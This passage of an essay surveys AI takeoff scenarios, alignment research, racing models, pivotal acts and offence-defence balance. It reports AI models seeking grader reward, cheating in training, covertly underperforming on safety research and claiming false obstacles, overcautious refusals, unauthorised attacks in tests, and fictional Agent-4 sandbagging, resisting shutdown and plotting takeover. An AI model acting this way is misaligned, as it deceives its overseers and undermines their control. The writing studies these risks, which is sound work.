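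A lab with a lead can also accept the extra computing and delays that more checking requires. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models took about 20% as much computing power as running them, and said that its teams must pause a flagged activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes a larger sacrifice in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled a model because it didn't stay reliably within its authorised limits or report accurately on its work. The company also reportedly paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its rivals were at most months away, so competition doesn't always prevent a lab from being cautious.

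In this scenario only one system has to be aligned, so the lab can put its best researchers and all of its checks on that system instead of hoping that dozens of labs each do well enough. This is Yudkowsky's old argument for a local strategy. It has the drawback he saw in 2008, that the one attempt has to succeed.

### What training rewards

A grader can only score what it can detect. If it always rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves just like a model whose goals match the developers'. The difference matters when the grader is wrong, or when no grader has power over the system any longer.

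*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model cares about what its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model cares about what the grader rewards, the two copies should act differently.

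The researchers tested versions from different stages of a training run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, showed a similar trend on average over 14 evaluations. The models' responses to user and developer preferences changed comparatively little when no grader was involved.

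These were unfinished versions of a 2025 model, and a released model also gets safety training. The usual way to correct a bad habit is to train the model on cases where the habit gives the wrong answer. But Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those cases too.

The mathematics of why such traits grow comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the Price equation is

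change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is how strongly a behaviour shows the trait and w is the factor by which training multiplies that behaviour's frequency. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and that one round of training multiplies the frequency of flattering answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The flattering share rises from 50% to 55%, even if the grader never looked for flattery and only gave higher marks to something that tends to accompany it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirmed the pattern in a small simulated model whose reward function ignored the trait entirely. The trait spread when it was correlated with the qualities that earned reward, and shrank when the correlation was negative.

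*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when RL environments are more diverse. A trick that works in only one of a thousand environments is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader will reward is reinforced in all of them. In the toy model, enough variety makes this reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first.

This argument overlooks that doing the job honestly and well also works in every environment with an accurate grader. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders make mistakes, so better graders would shrink that advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's character before heavy RL can also affect what RL amplifies, through dynamics in which tendencies that start out stronger are reinforced more. If a lab gives its model good habits early, later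 training might strengthen them.

A 2026 experiment at Anthropic supports both sides. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, which encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but it would do such things if researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. This gives some hope that a system that is no longer graded would fall back on decent values. But Hacker Opus had an ordinary Claude's ethics to fall back on, and nobody has tested whether a superintelligence would have them too.

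### When the AI does the safety research

The scenario depends on AIs doing alignment research at least as well as capabilities research. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse at alignment research than at capabilities research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the report at length. Staff had noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions on safety tasks and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project was stuck for days, then progressed quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

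To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

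Explicit refusals explain little of the gap. Without them it was still 5 percentage points, and it was 4.7 after OpenAI also removed the cases in which Astra wrote in its reasoning that it had decided to hold back. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Many safety tasks involve something that looks harmful, such as training another model to misbehave, and an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. IT之家 adds that OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

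That makes Astra's behaviour less sinister, but it doesn't solve the lab's problem. An aligned model with ethical doubts would say so, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this kind of surprise was a sign to back off from letting AI improve itself. If the figures held for research in general, the same AI workforce would get about 40% less done on safety than on capabilities, and the lab might not notice. In most of the sessions that first worried OpenAI's staff, the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

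The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during RL. One grader gave relatively favourable marks to quiet underperformance in some tests, but OpenAI could not establish that this was the cause. The company first noticed the behaviour on 20 August and published on 4 November, 76 days later, without a full explanation. In a takeoff ten times faster than normal, about two years of ordinary progress would happen in 76 days. The lab would have replaced the model long before it understood what was wrong, and the fault could have affected the research used to build the replacement.

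Other tests of Astra gave conflicting results about how aligned it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives the model a task that may be impossible and a chance to exceed its authorisation. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute ran different simulations, also without the standard safeguards. Eastern Eye reports that Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of those runs, against 6.3% for Sol.

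Astra often realised that it was being tested, which might explain some of the difference. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that one of OpenAI's main tests was contrived and easy to recognise, and notes that in at least half of the cases Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Apollo had early access to the model and, according to Transformer, concluded that this awareness made its tests much less informative. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next release showed still more signs of recognising tests and did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A lab therefore has to judge what its model would do with real power from tests that become less convincing as the model gets smarter.

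### How Agent-4 goes wrong, and how the lab recovers

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a similar sequence of failures in *AI 2027*, ending with a system that could take over. OpenBrain plans to align Agent-3 with existing methods, check that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to align its successor. The first step partly succeeds. Agent-3 isn't plotting against the company, but it tries to produce what looks good to its overseers instead of what is good. The check is inconclusive, but OpenBrain still has Agent-3 align its successor, partly because the company's methods seem to work well enough in practice.

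Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part is meant to make it honest, but where answers are hard to check, the training can't separate honest claims from claims that only sound honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives such as doing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown, but concern for what people want isn't one of them. It does most of its work as instructed, but holds back on the alignment research most likely to expose it and plans to align the next system, Agent-5, to itself.

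"AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a lab called OpenBrain that finds signs of misalignment in its AI, Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 may have been underperforming on purpose. Tools that look for particular kinds of thought inside the network also raise alarms. This evidence is not proof, and slowing down could let a Chinese lab that is two months behind catch up. In one ending, the company carries on and humans lose control. In the other, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

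OpenBrain then cuts the copies off from their shared memory and multiplies its alignment expertise by five by bringing in outside researchers. They question the copies separately, find that their stories conflict, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it has to reason in English that people can read. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The researchers try many training methods on it, compare its thoughts with the specification, and use the differences to learn how to build Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 helps to oversee Safer-3, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4. The sequence takes about six months.

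The recovery works because researchers can make mistakes with Safer-1 and survive them. This matters because people have made most technologies safe through trial and error. Trial and error stops working with a system that could take over after a single failure, so the lab has to hope that what it learned from Safer-1 also applies to Safer-4. By then, AIs have written most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the alignment team knows it may discover any misalignment too late.

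The slowdown ending also depends on a good deal of luck. One changed vote would have left the committee tied. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and regains it only because the US government gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power. Agent-4 also accepts its shutdown. In a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thought it plausible that such a system would not "go down without a fight". Kokotajlo and colleagues also say they do not recommend the slowdown ending.

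### How much safety can a racing lab afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the pressure to cut corners on safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

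Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk worth ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = μ / (en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en

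More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. If all capabilities are public, the best team always wins and only has to be safe enough to stay ahead of the second. With a lead of Δ, its safety level is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

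The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing how rivals are doing makes things worse, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Public rankings of AI models give today's labs much of this knowledge.

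The formula s = Δ/e partly supports Bradshaw's scenario, because it implies that a lab far enough ahead takes every precaution, and a fast takeoff is one way to get far ahead. However, the model assumes that a team can take any precaution it chooses and that s = 1 removes all danger. It leaves out the possibility that a lab does everything it knows how to do and still fails, or that takeoff is so fast that even a lab with a huge lead lacks time to run its checks.

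In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a rival at the highest level of enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this limit and ask when two rival states would stop. A state can pause, which makes its project completely safe, or race, which gains it some speed at a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both do the same thing, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival when

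C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology.

For two evenly matched states with W = 1, meaning the winner takes everything, and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If both states think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, they race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, either a joint pause or a joint race is stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If losing without a catastrophe is less bad, with W = 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9.

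If the leader's advantage gives it an 88% chance of winning, it pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The follower pauses only above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake, which is close to what happens when OpenBrain slows down.

Roussel and colleagues think a joint pause is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments have become more worried about losing control since 2023. But that worry doesn't mean a president would assign a high value to C, and the researchers acknowledge that the room for a moratorium still looks limited. The 15% is an assumption taken from expert surveys. The model includes only two states and one round, and it assumes no difficulty in checking who has really paused. It does show that racing isn't automatically the best choice, even for a state that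 cares only about itself.

### The slower course

People inside the labs also doubt that one careful company is enough. In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that the world needed broader measures. Kokotajlo's group published a detailed proposal for such measures, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

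In Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verifying that both are complying. In their summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the benefits of AI widely and keep the process reversible. The economy still roughly doubles every year. Compared with the fast scenario, the plan gives researchers years to understand a failure like Astra's before they build the next system, and people can follow the research that AIs do.

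The plan needs a treaty between rivals who have strong reasons to cheat, and it has to start before either side is sure the danger is real. Some critics think the plan targets the wrong thing, because they expect researchers to discover a much more efficient learning method, which might produce superintelligence on modest hardware that no inspector would find. They want limits on publishing AI research as well. Defenders reply that the plan is also meant to slow progress in algorithms, and that most such progress depends on large experiments. They also worry that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

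Others object that ten years may be far too short. If alignment is as distant as the Moon landing was for the ancient Greeks, a comparison one critic borrowed, a decade makes little difference and a ban of 25 years or more would be better. Plan A takes this objection seriously and includes a longer halt as an alternative. Other critics would rather limit the supply of AI chips than rely on holding back algorithms. Plan A lets computing power keep growing and does not expect the treaty to last forever. If the treaty collapsed early, the race would restart with far more chips than the labs have now, and the intelligence explosion could be faster than the one the treaty had prevented.

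## Could an aligned superintelligence stop later unaligned ones?

Building an aligned superintelligence doesn't stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. Rivals keep working, training gets cheaper, and eventually someone builds a dangerous system, through carelessness or on purpose. Bradshaw's scenario therefore needs the first system to protect the world from later ones. It could prevent people from building a dangerous system, defend the world against one that already exists, or deter people from building one by threatening to respond.

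### Prevention, defence and deterrence

Prevention needs the most surveillance, and the need grows over time. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips this year, and better methods cut that number by two thirds every year, it will take about two chips after ten years. Inspectors could start by watching a modest number of large data centres, but they would eventually have to watch almost everyone who owns a good computer. The protector also needs enough force to shut down a facility when its owner refuses, and the owner could be a state with nuclear weapons. But large training runs are slow, so the protector usually has weeks or months to act, and if it acts in time it never has to fight another superintelligence.

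Defence lets people build what they like and tries to make the result survivable. It requires less spying on laboratories and less coercion than prevention does, but much more trust, because the defender needs access to power grids and military networks to guard them. A system that thinks far faster than people do could finish an attack before they agreed on a response, so they would have to let the defender act immediately and explain afterwards.

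Deterrence may need less constant monitoring, but the protector has to identify whoever is responsible and make a threat they believe. Deterrence works better on governments than on terrorists, and it isn't good at preventing accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had breached another company, Hugging Face, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Fear of punishment might have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, but it could not have stopped agents already doing something their makers didn't intend. Threats by states to sabotage each other's AI projects have the same weakness.

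### Why a good AI might lose

A common hope, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that good AIs will stop bad ones. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steve Byrnes (2022) argued that in many situations the good AIs would fail, even if they were powerful.

Byrnes's first premise concerns the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources and is more likely to succeed at a given level of technology. Attackers often have the advantage because they need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. He was especially worried that a misaligned AI might attack early and ruthlessly by setting off a nuclear war, before societies have had time to strengthen their defences. Such an AI wouldn't have to invent a new weapon, since people have already built enough weapons to destroy civilisation.

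The second premise is that people may not trust a good AI enough to let it act. Their distrust seems reasonable, because it is hard to tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned. For example, both might request control of the electricity grid, one to protect it and the other to use it for its own ends. The good AI may therefore have only the resources that cautious people allow it, while an out-of-control AI takes whatever it can.

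The third premise is that a good AI obeys limits that a bad one ignores. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) examined what the law would permit a defender to do. A private security company has few options outside its clients' own systems. A police force can act only within its territory and after someone breaks the law, so it could do nothing about an AI that gained power legally, such as by persuasion. An army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war. Governments could relax these rules for defensive AIs, but the new rules might be dangerous. A lawful defender also has some advantages, such as money it can spend openly, public credibility and help from the authorities.

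Byrnes concluded from these premises that the world has to prevent out-of-control AIs from arising, and that better cybersecurity, global coordination and more resilient societies probably won't be enough. He saw three drastic alternatives. Someone could forcibly stop everyone from building AGI. People could rely on a friendly AI that is no longer corrigible, so they can't correct it or shut it down. Or the world could build an enormous defence system after a disaster had changed people's minds. He thought all three were unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively and partly because a mistake could be catastrophic. The second option is particularly awkward in a fast takeoff, because a lab would have to give up its ability to correct the AI while still unsure whether the alignment had worked.

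Barten and Martin are more hopeful about combining many imperfect defences, so that one layer catches what another misses. But their "single domain theorem" is that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for takeover, such as biology. Suppose, for illustration, that a domain has three independent layers and each stops 80% of attacks, so only 0.8% get through. With five such domains, the defence survives one attack in each with probability 0.992^5, or about 96%. Over a hundred such rounds, the probability falls to 0.992^500, or about 2%, so even a defence this good would still need some way to keep the number of serious attackers small.

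If there is a single leader, though, the defender may have most of the world's computing power and years of extra progress. Byrnes's first premise then has to be stronger than it sounds, because a newcomer with a thousandth of the protector's resources wins only if attacking takes about a thousandth of the resources that defending does. That is hard to believe for ordinary military conflict, but easier to believe for an engineered disease.

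### Obedient superintelligences in many hands

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, started from a more optimistic assumption but ended up almost as worried. In comments on Barten and Martin's article, he concluded that only nonproliferation (stopping the spread of powerful AI) or a benevolent takeover was likely to work in the long term.

Herd's argument assumes that alignment succeeds. The first AGIs will probably follow orders, because obedience seems easier to train than good values and because the people in charge like having power. If takeoff is fairly slow, the first owner could stop every rival project only by sabotaging them with more conventional methods and then monitoring the world. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and many owners wouldn't dare to try it. So AIs that can improve themselves spread to more and more owners, until one orders its AI to hide, grow stronger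 and take over. Herd expects that whoever strikes first will probably win. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once by many people, where each does better by attacking even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

Even if every AI is perfectly aligned, in the sense of doing what its owner wants, the risk of a takeover attempt depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 0.5% chance per year of attempting a takeover, independently of the others. With nine owners, roughly the number of nuclear-armed states, the chance of twenty years without an attempt is 0.995^180, or about 41%. With a hundred owners, it is below 0.01%.

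The strongest reply is that the argument contradicts itself. If the first attack wins, the first owner could have used the same advantage to end the danger, and if nobody has such an advantage, striking first doesn't win. This does weaken the argument, but a decisive act can still be very bloody, so decent owners might put it off and leave the worst one to go first. It may also be much easier to spend a few years stopping everyone else from taking over than to control the world permanently.

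Other critics pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice. If a war was obviously going to end in disaster, each AI would presumably warn its owner and suggest a deal. That should prevent some wars that start from stupidity, though it won't help against an owner who expects to win. Another reply was that fast-growing resources are as useful for defence as for attack. Herd answered that the worst owners would be the first to turn everything within reach into military industry, while better people hesitated to do that to the Earth, or even the Moon. This objection is about character more than technology, and it wouldn't apply to a protector that started growing early enough.

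After the discussion, Herd thought the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would see the danger, declare a global moratorium, use AI to help enforce it, and promise to share the benefits. A fast takeoff starts with one owner, so what happens next depends largely on whether that owner uses its head start to keep the number of owners low.

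### The pivotal act and its critics

A pivotal act, in Yudkowsky's usage, is a single large action that ends the danger from later unaligned AI. In the usual version, the first group with a powerful aligned system uses it to make rival projects impossible, for example by disabling the hardware they need. Opponents often say that one heroic deed doesn't solve a complex problem. *Pivotal acts means something specific* replies that such rules of thumb are too general. AGI is new, so the lack of past pivotal acts is weak evidence about it.

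The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a more specific objection in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe system, but he denied that the first lab should therefore attack the others. He argued that a lab's earlier systems will do surprising things, which the lab can show to influential outsiders who didn't previously believe in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the lab doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

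Critch also thought that planning a pivotal act does harm years before anyone could carry one out. A lab with such a plan has to hire people who accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop cooperating with it, and its own staff begin to suspect each other of disloyalty. If it gets a powerful system, it feels pressure to act before anyone can stop it. Rivals hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder.

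In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this fear would count as higher enmity, which makes teams less careful. A team that expects the winner to destroy its work has more to lose by coming second.

Critch wanted humanity to develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he objected to AI labs being the ones who plan to use them. A commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they have given up on persuading bodies like the United Nations in time. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed reaching the same safety through many actions by many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but involves fewer extreme risks. Another commenter paraphrased Yudkowsky as doubting that any such route avoids steps far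 outside what is politically acceptable.

Critch's objection is strongest while several labs are competing, because that is when fear changes how others behave. It is weaker once one lab has a superintelligence and its rivals are months from building theirs. But a lab can't easily keep open the option of stopping its rivals then while convincing everyone that it would never do so.

### Gentler routes

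A leading system might not have to attack anyone. Another of Critch's readers suggested that it could protect people directly (with vaccines, for instance), shut down other AIs only if they tried to harm many people, and help rivals reach compromises. Its lead in business and research could let it gain influence peacefully. The same reader admitted that this plan has a gap, because a less cautious project might overtake a cautious one.

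Safer software is the easiest part to start on. Finding flaws one at a time never ends, so Anthropic has argued for removing code that outsiders don't need to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* explains that this protects against all the unknown flaws in that code at once. After Anthropic reported its findings to OpenSSH, a widely used remote access program, a new version put about 20% of the code out of reach of users who had not logged in. Encryption is an even better example. A reply to *The offense defense balance rarely changes* points out that modern encryption massively favours defenders, that people widely assumed one form of it was impossible until the 1970s, and that online shopping now depends on it. A superintelligence might find more inventions that favour defenders.

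Defending against biological attacks looks harder than defending against cyberattacks. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attackers and cybersecurity as moderately favouring them, though they call these ratings speculative. Their proposed defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens, and designing and making vaccines quickly in many places. Even an excellent vaccine has to reach billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. Preparing for one kind of weapon may also give no protection against the next, so relying on defence alone requires a defence against every cheap and devastating weapon that anyone's AI can design. If powerful AI spreads before those defences exist, it will be hard to take back.

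Monitoring computing power avoids some of this by limiting who can build such an AI. It is feasible for now because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. States could track where the chips go, check what large data centres are doing and agree on ways to switch them off. How long it stays feasible depends on how far the hardware requirements fall. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a general intelligence to run on very modest hardware, although nobody knows when engineers could build one.

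Countries could also negotiate a ban on rival superintelligences and use the first one to help enforce it. The AI could look for signs of secret training, design inspections that detect it without revealing much else, and work out terms that each side prefers to cheating. Countries would be more likely to sign if they received a real share of the benefits. The ban would still have to be backed by force, but if most governments consented, whoever enforced it would face far fewer opponents. It would have to be in place early, because a government that distrusted the deal could otherwise rush its own project.

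Herd expects defences of the kind Barten and Martin discuss to work against AGI for months or years, but not against a superintelligence that can invent strategies no human would think of. He may be right about an unaligned superintelligence that has time to grow. But a protector with a large lead only needs its defences to hold long enough for it to notice a much weaker newcomer and stop it.

### The evidence from cybersecurity

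Cybersecurity is probably the best place to test these arguments, because AI already helps both attackers and defenders there. Between January and mid-November 2026, organisations around the world recorded more than 100,000 software flaws, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws. The share was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), so attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries.

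VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026), Patrick Garrity, the researcher responsible, thinks that for now AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. One reason is that software companies can search their own products. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one update to its Chrome browser, according to The Business Times.

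But a small percentage of a rapidly growing total can still mean more attacks. VulnCheck identified 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). It had added 1,363 to its catalogue in 2026 by mid-November. It had counted only 495 by the end of June, so if the counts are comparable, the monthly rate after June was more than double the rate in the first half of the year. Google's threat researchers use a narrower count and found a rise from 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). But the US government's list showed no increase as of late July. VulnCheck also found that attackers were getting faster, with the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known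 exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

Fixing software flaws is now the slowest part of defence. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives partners access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software, and it reports some findings to open-source projects itself. VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

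That comparison is a little unfair. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported by 2 November, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger, and notes that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data. Many reports also turn out to be false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of the 34 he had analysed weren't vulnerabilities.

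Even so, there is a backlog of candidate flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total of candidate flaws rose by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as people's capacity to check flaws, report them and deploy patches.

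A superintelligence could presumably remove much of that bottleneck by checking the reports and writing the patches itself. It would still need owners to install them, and some equipment never gets a patch. Clubic describes a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration, which the manufacturer stopped patching in March. VulnCheck saw the first attempt to exploit newly published flaws in it within 1 hour and 40 minutes. The permanent fix is to replace the controller in every affected shop. Byrnes's premise about trust applies here, since a protector could do this quickly only if thousands of owners let it in or it acted without their permission.

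The exploitation rate is much weaker evidence about a hostile superintelligence. Most attackers want money or information and use whatever is convenient, so the 1.4% measures which flaws they chose to use and were caught using. An AI trying to take over might need only a few flaws and could keep them secret until it was ready. Defenders also have an unusual advantage in software, because copying a patch takes almost no effort. The figures are good evidence against the idea that better AI automatically helps attackers more, and a strong reason to start repairs early. We can't infer from them who would win between two systems that are both far better than people, or whether biology will turn out like software.

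### How much power would the protector need?

The answer depends on the offence-defence balance, and a crude formula shows how. Let k be the amount a defender has to spend to stop an attack that costs 1. Suppose the protector and its potential attackers divide all the relevant resources between them, such as chips, energy and factories. To be secure, the protector then needs a share of at least

k / (1 + k)

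If defence takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, so that k is 0.1, the protector needs only 9% of the total and could be one strong institution among many. It needs half if defence and attack take equal resources, 91% if defence takes ten times as much as attack, and 99% if it takes a hundred times as much. Real conflicts are more complicated, and a surprise attack might succeed whatever share the protector holds. The protector can also keep potential attackers small, but then it needs the surveillance and force that prevention requires.

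The protector would also have to enforce its rules against people who threaten to retaliate, or a nuclear-armed state could refuse inspection. Any court, parliament or rival that could stop the protector from abusing its power might also be able to stop it from protecting, perhaps when protection is most needed. People could try to limit the protector to narrow tasks, but they would depend on its design and its owner's honesty to keep those limits in place.

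If defence is easy, people can also defend themselves against the superintelligence that protects them, so a greedy or cruel owner can do only limited damage with it. They can't do this if attack is easy, and the world then has to give the superintelligence so much power that everyone's safety depends on what its owner wants.

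## Who would control the superintelligence, and what would it aim for?

A lab that solved alignment would still have to choose whose wishes its superintelligence follows. The choice is hard because an aligned superintelligence offers whoever it obeys the same control of the world that a misaligned one may take from everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) set out this dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*, and they think that probably no human is trustworthy enough to have that power.

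### Does the dilemma hold?

The fear of misaligned AI mostly comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that seizing extreme power has downsides, and that a moderate amount may serve most goals about as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than its opponents. They also point out that more power keeps helping with a goal like "maximize pleasure", which has no limit in time or space, unlike "have fun tonight", which can be finished.

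Others doubt that a trained system would pursue a single goal, since it might instead have many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. But a system that can do every kind of intellectual work presumably has to plan, and a planner will notice that power is useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare the situation to powerful aliens on their way to Earth. People wouldn't feel safe even if every theory about the aliens' motives turned out to be worthless. These arguments don't prove that misaligned AI would take over, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim they do. The objections do suggest that some designs, such as systems with limited goals, are less dangerous than others.

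The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that aligned AI is dangerous because, by definition, it tries to do what its operators want, so they can use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this conclusion is hasty. They describe alignment as a match between the AI's goals and those of some group. The AI gives no weight to anyone outside the group, but nobody is left out if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally.

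A lab can use the same training methods on behalf of a much smaller group, though. In constitutional AI, a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. The Anthropic researchers who introduced the method acknowledged in 2022 that it also makes "pernicious systems" easier to train. A company that knows how to align an AI with humanity could also align it with its chief executive, which is probably easier because the company can ask the chief executive what to do.

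Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to take over but not reliably enough to carry out somebody's long and complicated plot. It might also be the worst of both, obedient enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still liable to turn on its owners later. So the danger is a trade-off more than a strict dilemma. Roughly,

P(disaster) = (1 − a)t + am

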